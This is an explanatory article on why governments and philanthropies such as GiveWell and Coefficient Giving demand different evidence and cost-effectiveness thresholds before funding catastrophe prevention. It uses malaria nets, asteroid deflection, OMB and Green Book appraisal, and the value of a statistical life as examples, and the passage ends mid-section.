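# Why Governments and Philanthropies Ask for Different Evidence Before Funding Catastrophe Prevention

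## What is an evidence bar, and why can catastrophe prevention not be tested in a trial?

Governments and philanthropic foundations both spend money to prevent deaths, but they often want different kinds of evidence first. Some foundations fund only programmes that researchers have tested by comparing thousands of people who received them with thousands who did not. Governments buy asteroid surveys, vaccine stockpiles and airport security without such a comparison.

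Mosquito nets are the standard example of a programme with proof behind it. In August Coefficient Giving (2026), a philanthropic funder in San Francisco, announced its largest grant ever, $276 million shared with the charity evaluator GiveWell, for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). GiveWell expects the nets to avert about 67,000 deaths, mostly of children under five. Its estimate starts from randomised trials, which assign people or places by chance to receive a programme or go without it, then compare outcomes. The two groups then differ only by the programme and by luck, and statisticians can calculate how much difference luck is likely to make. Cochrane's *Insecticide-treated nets for preventing malaria*, a 2018 review, pools 23 such trials. Five of them, with 200,833 participants, compared child deaths with and without treated nets. Nets cut deaths from all causes by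 17% (plausible range 11% to 23%), saving 5.6 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected.

The Near-Earth Object Surveyor is a programme against a global catastrophe. NASA (2026) reported in October that work continues on this space telescope, which will search for asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth. No trial has shown that such a telescope prevents deaths, and none could, because a trial would have to compare Earth with other inhabited planets that had no such telescope.

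### How sure, and how much good per dollar

An evidence bar is how strong the proof must be that a programme works before a funder pays for it. A funding bar is the minimum good per dollar that the funder will accept, whatever the quality of the evidence. A programme can meet either bar without meeting the other.

GiveWell has both an evidence bar and a funding bar, and in 2022 it changed only the first. *Changes to our top charity criteria and a new giving option* introduced a requirement that top charities have a high likelihood of significant impact. GiveWell kept its funding bar the same: a grant had to do ten times as much good as giving the same money to poor households in cash. Deworming and GiveDirectly both dropped off the list. Deworming pills cost very little and have a small chance of raising children's incomes much later in life, so they met the funding bar, but GiveWell was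 not sure enough of the effect. GiveDirectly gives out cash, which is the benchmark, so it could not meet the funding bar, though GiveWell still called it outstanding. Deworming stayed eligible for money from a separate fund for riskier grants, which has a lower evidence bar but, as a GiveWell staff member explained to a reader, the same cost-effectiveness bar.

GiveWell's fund for top charities was then called the Maximum Impact Fund. A reader objected that it no longer maximised anything, since it now excluded gambles with a higher expected value. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If one programme will certainly save 100 lives and another, at the same price, has a 1% chance of saving 20,000, the gamble saves 200 lives in expectation, but a strict evidence bar still rules it out. Hits-based giving is the opposite policy of funding many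 projects that will probably fail, because a few large successes may make up for the rest. GiveWell later renamed the fund the Top Charities Fund, as its chief executive, Hassenfeld, explains in *The Maximum Impact Fund is now the Top Charities Fund*.

Weak evidence can count against a programme even where there is no evidence bar. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) includes a benefit from higher adult incomes, which rests on two studies of old malaria eradication campaigns. GiveWell doubts the quality of those studies, so it discounts their result by 70% and counts the rest. An evidence bar would instead exclude a programme whose evidence was too weak, however much good it promised.

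Governments tend to set their funding bar through cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs and benefits in money. To price the prevention of one expected death, they use the value of a statistical life, which is derived from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Health funders often count healthy life-years instead, each equal to one year of life in full health. Both kinds of funder have a bar because of opportunity cost, the good that the same money would have done in its best alternative use.

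When nobody knows how far a programme reduces a risk, an analyst can calculate the break-even risk reduction, which is the smallest fall in the probability of a catastrophe that would make the programme worth its cost. A $1 billion programme against a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage breaks even if it lowers the probability by one in 10,000. A funder can use this figure to see what the programme must achieve to clear the funding bar, but the figure is not evidence that the programme achieves it.

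### The size of the trial

How large would a trial have to be? For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the usual formula for the number in each arm (the group with the programme, or the group without it) is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the yearly risk without the programme and p₂ the yearly risk with it. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of finding an effect when the programme has none, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size. The term in square brackets measures the random scatter in the outcomes. Because the difference in risk is squared in the denominator, halving the effect roughly quadruples the required size of the trial.

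Suppose nets cut child deaths from 20 to 16 per 1,000 a year. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.035344 / 0.000016, or about 17,300 child-years in each arm. Researchers would expect about 346 deaths in the arm without nets and 277 in the arm with them. A trial of this size is large but feasible. The *Comprehensive review of the evidence* on community health care lists net trials with 5,000 to 10,000 children in each arm, and two years of follow-up would give 10,000 to 20,000 child-years per arm.

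The real requirement is higher, because most net trials assign whole groups such as villages, and children in one village share mosquitoes. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of children per village and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 100 children per village and a ρ of 0.005, both chosen for illustration, 17,300 becomes about 26,000, which is still possible.

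If a programme halves the annual risk of a global catastrophe, from 0.2% to 0.1%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.002995 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 world-years in each arm.

That is not much more than the net trial needed. Rarity alone does not rule out a trial, since halving the risk is a large effect and large effects are easier to detect. But a net trial can enrol many children, and there is only one Earth. Researchers would need 23,500 Earths with the programme and 23,500 without it, all observed for a year, or two Earths observed for more than four times as long as people have had writing. The trial would also be hard to justify ethically, since about 47 catastrophes would occur in the untreated arm and about 23 in the treated one.

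Running a trial for longer would not solve the problem either, because researchers cannot leave anyone out. Deflecting an asteroid is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid, and one person's safety does not reduce another's. A trial needs an untreated group, but researchers cannot withhold the benefit of a deflected asteroid from half of humanity. They can only compare the world before the programme with the world after it, and many other things change in between.

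This limit applies to global catastrophes, not to all disasters. Fires are rare in any one house, but there are enough houses to make a trial of smoke alarms feasible. Trials can also test parts of a global programme. A government could randomly choose which districts get new disease laboratories, then count how many days each district takes to report an outbreak. The result would be good evidence about reporting speed, but estimating whether faster reports lead to fewer pandemics would require a model.

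### Evidence without a trial

Near misses are one source of evidence. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Incidents like this prove that a path to catastrophe exists and show how far along it events have gone. They are harder to turn into a probability, because someone has to guess how many near misses there are for each disaster, and there has been no nuclear war between great powers to calibrate that guess. The same incident can also be interpreted as a sign that the system nearly failed or that its last safeguard worked.

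Smaller disasters allow more reliable estimates of larger ones when both follow the same pattern. The asteroid that exploded over Siberia in 1908 was about 130 feet across and did damage up to 22 miles away, according to ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026). Small asteroids strike more often than large ones and obey the same physics, so astronomers can use frequent small impacts to estimate the risk of rare large ones with some confidence. Outbreaks are less regular. Matthew Burnett, who worked on a United Nations pandemic programme, recounts in Newsday how bird flu, the 2009 swine flu and the 2014 Ebola outbreak kept money coming in. Those outbreaks were real warnings, but they involved three different diseases, so they are of limited use for estimating the risk from a fourth.

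Models combine such pieces, and a model is only as reliable as its weakest input. The Pandemic Fund's *Global Health Security and the Elusive Economic Lens* lists effects that analysts struggle to model: the money saved by preventing a disaster, losses that occur once in a generation, and knock-on damage to supply chains and schooling.

Forecasts fill gaps that models leave. Anyone can check a forecaster's record on questions that resolve within a year or two, but for rare events the record barely helps. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, another puts it at 0.1%, and a century then passes without one. The chance of that happening was 82% under the first forecast and 90% under the second. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now give the lower one a probability of about 52.5%. The same calculation applies when a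 funder cites the absence of disaster as proof that a programme has halved the risk.

Engineers and doctors can still test individual components of prevention, such as a vaccine in volunteers, a scanner at an airport or a safeguard on an AI system. The cleanest such test so far took place in space.

### DART

On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed a 580-kilogram spacecraft, the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), into the asteroid Dimorphos at 6.1 kilometres per second. Dimorphos is about 150 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Before the impact, each orbit took 11 hours and 55 minutes.

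According to *DART's epic asteroid crash*, the researchers decided beforehand that the collision would count as a success if it shortened Dimorphos's orbit by at least 73 seconds. They expected a change of about seven minutes if the collision threw off no debris, and up to 40 minutes if Dimorphos was a loose pile of rocks. The orbit shortened by 33 minutes, give or take one.

Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues (2023) found in *Momentum transfer from the DART mission kinetic impact on asteroid Dimorphos* that the impact slowed the asteroid along its orbit by 2.7 millimetres per second. They also estimated β, the momentum the asteroid gained divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. A β of 1 means the debris thrown off by the impact added nothing, and a β above 2 means the debris's recoil added more momentum than the spacecraft did. Their best estimate was 3.6, assuming Dimorphos is as dense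 as Didymos, the asteroid it orbits. No one had measured the density of Dimorphos, and β ranged from 2.2 to 4.9 across the plausible densities.

Hardly anyone doubts that the spacecraft moved the asteroid, even though there was only one impact, with no control group and no random assignment. Astronomers had timed the orbit for years and could predict it closely, and nothing else would have shortened it by 33 minutes that night. They could therefore compare the new orbit with the predicted one instead of with a control group. Trials are most useful where outcomes vary a lot for unknown reasons and the effect is modest, as with child deaths in a village. Where outcomes would otherwise be steady and the effect is huge, a single test can meet a very high evidence bar.

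Scientists are still working out how reliably a spacecraft impact can deflect an asteroid. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) reports that a European probe found a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos, the asteroid tumbling, and hundreds of loose boulders moving around the pair. The article also says the deflection was larger than models predicted. It did exceed the seven-minute figure, but not the whole range of predictions, and Cheng and colleagues found their β in line with earlier simulations. They leave open whether β stays above two for other types of asteroid.

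Deflection also depends on warning time. If an asteroid's speed changed by 2.7 millimetres per second, a straight-line estimate would put it about 850 kilometres off its old course after ten years. Orbital mechanics can increase that to perhaps three times as much, still well short of the Earth's radius of 6,400 kilometres. NASA therefore calls early detection the key, but detection is incomplete. Astronomers have now catalogued 40,000 near-Earth asteroids, according to Todd (2026) in *Scientists have found 40,000 asteroids that could hit Earth*. They have found only about 30% of near-Earth asteroids between 100 and 300 metres across, the class that includes Dimorphos, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Астрономы каталогизировали 40-тысячный околоземный астероид*, on the Russian technology site iXBT.

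Suppose astronomers have a 30% chance of finding a dangerous asteroid in time, a figure used here as a stand-in. The other figures are invented. A government has a 50% chance of launching a spacecraft in time, and a test raises confidence that the spacecraft's impact would deflect the asteroid from 50% to 90%. The test raises the expected share of strikes averted from 7.5% (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5) to 13.5% (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9). A large improvement in one step therefore adds six percentage points to the total, and the test does not change the chance that an asteroid is on its way.

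### A real danger is not a working remedy

Evidence that a danger exists is different from evidence that a given programme reduces it, and arguments for catastrophe prevention often offer one where the listener needs the other. DART supplied strong evidence about a remedy for asteroid strikes but none about how often they happen. After COVID-19, nobody needs persuading that pandemics are dangerous, and The Pandemic Fund notes that countries can already identify the gaps in their preparedness. But finance ministries still lack a trusted estimate of the return on filling any particular gap. Juan Lubroth, formerly the UN's chief veterinary officer, told Burnett, "If you prevented it, you can't show the result."

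Funding malaria nets also takes both kinds of evidence. The trials show how well nets work, but not how large the danger is. They ran between 1987 and 2001, before resistance to the insecticide spread, so applying their results today takes some judgement. For the DRC grant, GiveWell added a comparison of neighbouring households on either side of province borders, where only one side had recently received nets. It found fewer infections and fewer child deaths on the side with nets. GiveWell's *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* gives a malaria death rate of 0.88% a year for young children without nets. This figure comes from a model based on little direct data on malaria deaths. GiveWell checked it against household surveys, conversations with clinicians and a study of tissue samples from Sierra Leone.

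In GiveWell's 2023 analysis for Uganda, the estimate of the danger adds more uncertainty than the estimate of how well nets protect against it. Staff gave each input a range based on their own sense of how unsure they were. Moving the protective effect of nets, which has been tested in trials, across its range changes the programme's value from 14 to 17 times that of cash. Moving the malaria death rate across its range changes it from 8 to 21 times.

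A funder also has to consider its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The DRC grant will pay for about 92 million nets, and GiveWell thinks half of them would have reached people anyway. By that estimate, the grant's counterfactual impact is about 46 million nets, even though the donor could be credited with all 92 million. Results that observers can credit to a particular funder or grant are called attributable impact. The trials compared nets with no nets, so they do not show what would have happened without a particular funder.

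## What evidence do governments and philanthropies ask for before they pay?

Evidence requirements differ most between philanthropies that fund only programmes tested in trials and governments buying security, which ask for far less. Elsewhere the difference is small, or governments ask for more evidence than philanthropies do. Governments accept estimates for most of their spending, and some philanthropies deliberately fund untested ideas.

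| Practice | Evidence the funder wants first | Does weak evidence alone rule a programme out? | How the funder judges value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government regulation and ordinary spending | The best available estimate of costs and benefits, with its assumptions written down | Rarely | Benefits against costs, in money where possible |
| Government security and emergency spending | Costs, and usually tests of the equipment | Rarely | Often the cheapest way to reach a goal that politicians have already chosen |
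| Trial-based philanthropy | Trials, reasons to think the results carry over, and checks on delivery | Yes | Good done per dollar, compared with a benchmark |
| Hits-based philanthropy | A clear goal, a plausible route to it and a capable team | No, if the possible gain is large enough | Expected value per dollar |

### Regulation and ordinary spending

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues instructions for analysing both regulations and spending, with Circular A-4 covering regulations. An agency must submit an analysis of any rule likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, according to *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, an official list of frequently asked questions. The agency must explain which market failure the rule would fix, compare the rule with alternatives, and estimate the costs and benefits. For rules with effects above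 $1 billion a year, analysts must also estimate how likely different results are.

Analysts do not have to run a randomised trial, and when they cannot put a figure on the benefits, they can use a break-even calculation. Suppose a security rule for chemical plants costs $200 million a year, and an attack on a plant would do $10 billion of damage. The rule breaks even if it prevents one attack every 50 years, and officials then have to judge whether that is plausible.

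The Biden administration revised A-4 in November 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the new version had a discount rate of 2%, meaning that analysts shrink a future benefit by 2% for each year of waiting. The new version also recommended giving extra weight to benefits for poorer people and counting effects worldwide. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025 and restored the 2003 version, with its rates of 7% and 3%, under an order quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

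A benefit of $1 billion that arrives in 50 years is worth $372 million today at a 2% discount rate, $228 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%. The reversal therefore makes it harder for prevention with distant benefits to qualify for funding, but it does not change how strong the proof has to be.

Economists disagree about the right discount rate. EDGI, a network of environmental researchers, says experts widely support 2%. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) suggests a default nearer 3%, with 2% as the low case and 4% or 5% as the high one. Cordes reviewed the 2023 draft of the circular for OMB and still considers the 2003 version useful, but thinks it should be broader.

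For spending programmes the instructions are in OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992). They apply to programmes with measurable effects over three years or more, and agencies must follow them in any analysis they send to OMB to support a budget request. The main test is net present value (NPV):

NPV = Σ (E[Bₜ] − E[Cₜ]) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, E[ ] is the expected value, r is the discount rate (7% in the standard case), and Σ is the sum over all years. A programme with a positive total makes society richer, and OMB generally prefers it.

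Suppose a programme costs $100 million now and has a 2% chance of preventing a $20 billion loss ten years from now. The expected benefit is $400 million, which discounting at 7% reduces to $203 million. The net present value is $103 million, so the programme passes, although it has a 98% chance of achieving nothing. OMB also asks for a second calculation that multiplies public spending by 1.25, because taxes do some economic damage. The programme passes that too, with a net present value of $78 million.

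On paper, the American test for ordinary spending has a funding bar but hardly any evidence bar. Agencies do have to report the basis for probabilities such as the 2%, use objective estimates where they can, and show how the answer changes when the main assumptions change. They should also plan to evaluate the programme once it is running. But they can use a probability based on a model and expert judgement, which a charity hoping to join GiveWell's top list could not.

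OMB also replaced A-94 in 2023, but on 8 April 2025 the budget director, Vought (2025), revoked that revision and reinstated the 1992 text in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. In March 2026, OMB (2026) updated the appendix of discount rates for leases and cost comparisons. Those rates do not apply to cost-benefit analysis of public investment, so the 7% rate remains.

For any significant spending, British government departments must follow *The Green Book* (2026), which HM Treasury, the finance ministry, reissued in a shorter form on 5 February. They have to set out a theory of change, the chain of cause and effect from the money to the intended result, and support it with good evidence. That evidence can come from evaluations of earlier programmes, academic research or comparisons with other countries. HM Treasury accepts that the evidence is "often incomplete or inconclusive".

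To account for the uncertainty, officials raise the estimated costs and lower the estimated benefits, because people who propose projects tend to be too hopeful. They also calculate switching values, the points at which a changed assumption would stop an option being good value. A break-even risk reduction is one example.

A government may ask for stronger evidence after it approves a programme. A separate guide, the Magenta Book, covers evaluation at that stage, and the UK government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) lists "test and learn" among the parts that officials substantially revised in May. A government department can therefore pay for a programme before evaluating it, while a philanthropy that relies on trials wants the evaluation first.

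The British government's funding standard is also flexible. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* rejects fixed thresholds for the ratio of benefits to costs. A project can still be good value if its measured benefits fall short of its costs, because some benefits have no price.

Prevention is also easier to justify under British discount rates than under American ones. The February edition sets a rate of 3.5% for the first 30 years and lower rates after that, but only 1.5% for effects on health and life. A death prevented 50 years from now therefore keeps about 48% of its value, compared with 3% at the American rate of 7%. After complaints about its approach to discounting, HM Treasury commissioned an independent review, the *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026*.

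Neither the American nor the British government fully counts the harm from a global catastrophe. American analysts report effects on foreigners separately from the main total, and British analysts generally leave them out, except when they appraise foreign aid. If an asteroid telescope protects eight billion people, the main calculation counts only the benefits to one country's people.

### Defence and emergencies

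Governments usually do not value the benefits of defence in money. OMB lets analysts use cost-effectiveness analysis when they cannot put a monetary value on benefits, or when a policy decision already requires the government to provide them. OMB notes that comparisons of defence systems often fall into this category. HM Treasury likewise treats effects on national security as generally having no monetary value, and the Ministry of Defence's *Appraisal in MOD* confirms that the ministry uses cost-effectiveness analysis for this reason.

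Suppose ministers decide that the country must be able to detect any aircraft within 400 kilometres of its coast. One radar network can do this for £2 billion and another for £3 billion. The analysts can recommend the cheaper one without estimating how much the radar lowers the probability of an attack or judging whether that reduction is worth £2 billion.

The Green Book also lets officials appraise one part of a programme without justifying the whole. In HM Treasury's example, the team choosing signals for a new railway line can take the need for the railway as given, because signals are worth nothing without a line. This is sensible for railways, where somebody has already forecast the number of passengers. A team choosing radar can likewise take the need for air defence as given, but whoever has to justify air defence as a whole must still deal with the benefit that is hardest to measure.

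American law requires the military to test major weapons under realistic conditions before full production. Like DART, these tests can show that a device works. They don't show whether owning it deters an enemy, and the military does not have to prove that it does before buying.

Some decisions avoid even the ordinary paperwork. Executive Order 12866, which governs the review of American regulations, exempts most rules about military and foreign affairs and lets agencies shorten the review in an emergency. Congress can get around its own budget limits by labeling spending as an emergency. A-94 doesn't bind Congress, since it applies only to executive branch agencies.

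When a threat is urgent, governments will fund a product on weaker evidence, but they can still require strong evidence for other decisions, such as whether to let people use it. In April and July 2020 the US government committed up to $955 million to developing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The Food and Drug Administration then waited for results from a trial with about 30,000 volunteers before it authorised the vaccine in December.

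That trial produced a result quickly because COVID-19 was so widespread that many unvaccinated volunteers caught it. Researchers could not run the same trial of a vaccine stockpiled against a disease that is not yet spreading. They could measure volunteers' immune responses, but would have to infer how well the vaccine prevents the disease.

For defence and emergency spending, officials still compare costs and test equipment, but they usually don't have to estimate how much disaster the money will prevent.

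### What a trial-based funder wants besides a trial

GiveWell's top charities run four kinds of programme: malaria medicine for children in the rainy season, mosquito nets, vitamin A supplements, and small payments to parents who get their babies vaccinated. Researchers have tested all four in randomised trials. GiveWell then has to work out whether a result from one place and time will hold in another, and whether the charity delivers the programme.

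GiveWell may expect a much smaller benefit from a vitamin A programme than the original trial found. The supplements mainly help children who are short of the vitamin. Suppose, with invented figures, that a trial found 20% fewer deaths in a region where 60% of children were deficient. If only 30% are deficient in the district where a charity now wants to work, GiveWell might halve the expected effect to 10%. If household surveys show that the capsules reach 80% of the children there, the estimate falls to 8%. If staff also suspect that the trial overstated the benefit by about a quarter, they might lower it to 6%. The estimate is still based on a trial, but it is less than a third of the trial's result, so preventing each death would cost more than three times as much as that result implied.

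Monitoring matters because even a good product may not be delivered or used. Trucks break down, officials count boxes that never left the warehouse, and families keep new mosquito nets in their packaging. Charities that distribute nets therefore survey households afterwards to find out whether the nets arrived and whether people sleep under them. Trials have already tested whether nets prevent malaria, so the surveys do not test that again.

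GiveWell (2026) calls its cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough". Staff have to judge, often with little information, how likely a programme is to work as well in practice as it did in the study. They do not rely on the figures alone, and when two charities have similar estimates, they give a lot of weight to track record.

Trials also don't stop estimates from changing. GiveWell now thinks that GiveDirectly's cash programme, one of the most heavily studied in the field, does three to four times as much good per dollar as it previously believed, and it no longer uses the programme as its benchmark. Requiring strong evidence gives a donor more confidence that a programme does some good than about how much good it does.

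The $100 million programme with a 2% chance of success would pass OMB's test but fail GiveWell's test for a top charity. GiveWell could be wrong to turn it down, since the expected benefit is twice the cost, but the true chance of success might easily be 0.2%, which would mean an expected loss of about $80 million. Without trial evidence, a funder has to decide how far to trust the estimated probability, and GiveWell's top-charity rule lets it avoid much of that decision.

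### Funding ideas that will probably fail

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates the opposite approach with two hypothetical grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 deaths. The other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Both have an expected cost of $2,000 per death prevented, and Coefficient Giving considers them equally promising.

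The choice is harder in practice than in this example, which supplies the probability. A grant can be risky even when the evidence about it is excellent, as with a lottery whose odds are known, but for a real grant the 10% would be a guess. If the true chance were 5%, the risky grant would prevent 250 deaths in expectation, half as many as the safe one. Coefficient Giving admits that its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than not, and accepts this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants.

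When strong evidence is lacking, the funder's staff ask how large the problem is, whether other funders neglect it, and whether there is a workable way to make progress. They look for people with good track records and for goals clear enough that everyone would recognise success. If they cannot tell what success would look like, they do not fund the project. They also consider the worst plausible result, such as a clumsy lobbying campaign that sets back its own cause.

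Coefficient Giving does not seek consensus on grants because it believes committees filter out unusual ideas. Senior leaders formally approve grants but often defer to the specialist who knows the field, and one grant went from proposal to approval in three days. To guard against overconfidence, the organisation has specialists forecast each grant's chance of success and compares the forecasts with the results. This provides some evidence about the staff's judgement, but not about the programme itself. The method also works better for a grant that should produce a result in two years than for one meant to prevent a catastrophe thirty years from now.

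The record includes some large successes. In 2017 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began funding David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which wanted to design proteins with unproven machine learning methods. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Grants to animal welfare groups helped win promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens.

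It also lists failures and disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a technique for spreading a chosen gene through wild mosquitoes, have advanced the science but not yet saved any lives. After COVID-19 it paid for advocacy for stronger pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed government funding never came through. Many research projects finished without moving their field forward, and some never finished.

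These examples show that big hits happen. They are weaker evidence that the method works on average, because Coefficient Giving chose them, like its historical cases such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, after it knew the results. A better test would compare the total good done by every grant made in one year with the good the same money would have done through GiveWell. Even that might take decades, since one hit could do more good than all the other grants combined.

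### Should foundations take more risks than governments?

In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues that foundations are hard to reconcile with democracy. Companies that sell bad products lose customers and politicians who waste money can lose elections, but a foundation has neither customers nor voters, and it enjoys tax advantages while spending on whatever its donor prefers. Reich thinks foundations can justify themselves through what he calls discovery, which means paying for long, uncertain experiments that politicians and companies would avoid, then leaving the public to decide whether government should adopt the ones that succeed.

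Coefficient Giving similarly says that philanthropies like it are freer to back ideas that take decades or sound odd, because governments have to justify themselves to voters and businesses to shareholders.

Philanthropies ask for more evidence on mosquito nets than governments do on missile defence. If accountability makes funders cautious, we would expect governments to ask for more. Reich's argument is about how foundations ought to behave, so a cautious foundation does not refute it. But his argument makes trial-based philanthropy look odd, because by the time GiveWell recommends a programme to donors, researchers have already done most of the discovery, and a government could fund the programme with little political risk.

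One reply is that philanthropy can give donors objectionable power over other people even when those people benefit, as Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022). On her view, a foundation that funded bold and successful experiments would still be obliged to explain why it got to choose them.

Governments often take large risks with unproven ideas, which is also evidence against the claim that elections make them timid. In *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013), the economist Mariana Mazzucato describes how public money paid for the early research behind the internet and satellite navigation, long before private investors saw a profit in it. Mazzucato was mainly disputing the belief that private investors are the ones who take bold risks, but her cases also suggest that elections make governments timid about some things and not others.

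### One programme under four sets of rules

Suppose the $100 million programme from earlier is a proposed network of laboratories for spotting new diseases. Its estimated 2% chance of preventing a $20 billion loss comes from a model and a panel of experts.

An American health agency could present the early-warning network to OMB with a positive net present value and a page of caveats. If the government had already declared early warning a security requirement, analysts might ignore the 2% and look for the cheapest network that met the requirement. Coefficient Giving would want to know who was running the network and whether $100 million could do more good elsewhere. GiveWell could not make it a top charity, however good the team, because no trial could show that it prevents pandemics.

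So only the trial-based funder would turn the network down for lack of proof, and security officials would be the least likely to ask for it. This contrast is between two ways of spending money, and governments and philanthropies each have more than one. GiveWell has its fund for riskier grants, and Coefficient Giving, which once approved a grant in three days, also helped pay for the mosquito nets in the DRC. The US government paid to develop Moderna's vaccine without asking for a trial first, but required a trial of 30,000 people before allowing the vaccine into general use.

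A low standard of evidence does not guarantee funding either. After COVID-19, Coefficient Giving's grantees lobbied for pandemic funding that would not have needed a randomised trial to get through Congress, but most of it still failed to pass.

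## How much will each pay to prevent a death?

The US Department of Transportation considers a safety rule worthwhile if it costs up to $14.2 million for each death it prevents. In its global health work, Coefficient Giving will pay about $4,000. This gap explains much of the apparent difference in how much evidence they require. Before spending $142 million, transport officials have to believe that the money will prevent at least ten deaths, while Coefficient Giving would have to believe that it will prevent about 35,500. Even if both funders interpret weak evidence in the same way, it might convince them that the money would prevent ten deaths but not 35,500.

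### What people pay for their own safety

The $14.2 million is the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. It comes from *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for inflation and rising incomes. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die.

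Economists infer these amounts mainly from wages, because employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) explains how officials chose the current method. They found 15 wage studies that used a full count of American deaths at work, dropped six, and averaged the other nine to get $9.1 million in 2012 prices. One of the dropped studies implied $36 million, which they considered implausible. The department applies the same value to everyone, whatever their age or income.

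This method makes sense for a department that spends taxpayers' money on taxpayers' safety. If drivers would each pay $1,420 for safer roads that cost them $1,000 each, building the roads makes them better off. Its officials do not have to work out whether the same money would save more lives in the Congo.

If each death costs 40 years of life, an assumption used throughout this section, $14.2 million per death is $355,000 per year of life.

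### What else the money could do

Coefficient Giving also starts from what people would give up for a longer life. Its *Cost-Effectiveness* reports that most studies find people would trade between six months' and ten years' income for one more healthy year. For someone earning $50,000, that is between $25,000 and $500,000, and Coefficient Giving uses $100,000. The government's $355,000 is higher but within the same range.

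Coefficient Giving won't pay anything close to $100,000 for a healthy life-year. Its bar for global health is now about "1,000x", meaning each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, so it will pay at most $100. The government will pay about 3,550 times as much. It values a year of life 3.55 times as highly, and the remaining factor of 1,000 comes from opportunity cost.

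Most of that 1,000 reflects how poor some people are. Coefficient Giving assumes that a 1% raise does the same amount of good for anyone, so a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone living on $500 a year as for someone living on $50,000. A philanthropy can nearly always find very poor people to give cash to, so it has little reason to accept less than 100x. Coefficient Giving originally set its bar at 100x, according to *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, which it published in 2019 under its old name, Open Philanthropy. By then GiveWell had found health programmes that did roughly 5 to 15 times as much good as cash and could absorb hundreds of millions of dollars, so the bar rose towards 1,000x.

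Staff then reviewed 33 of their larger grants for American policy and scientific research, worth $73 million. By their own rough estimates, all 33 beat the 100x bar, but only eight reached 1,000x. The other 25 had become less attractive because Coefficient Giving had found better uses for its money, not because the evidence for them had weakened.

The bar was about 2,100x in 2023 and 2,000x in December 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). In July 2026 it fell to 1,000x. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the organisation now expects far more money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and from other donors. A funder that pays for the best programmes first has to move down its list as its budget grows. A programme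 that provided a healthy life-year for $80 would have been too expensive in June 2026 but acceptable in August, even if the evidence for it had not changed.

GiveWell lowered its bar from 8 to 6 times its benchmark earlier in 2026. It defines the benchmark as the good done by giving cash to people who live on about $2.15 a day, counting only what the money lets them buy. GiveWell estimates in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that the change may allow about $90 million of grants this year that it might not otherwise have made. Coefficient Giving calculates that its 1,000x is worth about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, so GiveWell's bar is still a little higher. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced Coefficient Giving's latest commitment and acknowledged that extra funding makes each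 additional grant less cost-effective.

Coefficient Giving's limit is $4,000 per death prevented, or $100 a year for 40 years. Actual prices are close to that. The grant for nets in the DRC comes to roughly $4,100 per death prevented. GiveWell (2026) reports directing $427 million in its 2025 financial year to programmes it expects to save 86,000 lives. That is about $5,000 per life, although some of the money paid for other benefits, such as higher incomes.

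### A $400 billion programme that passes

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* has the figures needed to assess a very large programme against global catastrophe at these two prices. The chapter appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection about the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. But they argue that the US government should spend much more on prevention even if it cares only about people alive today.

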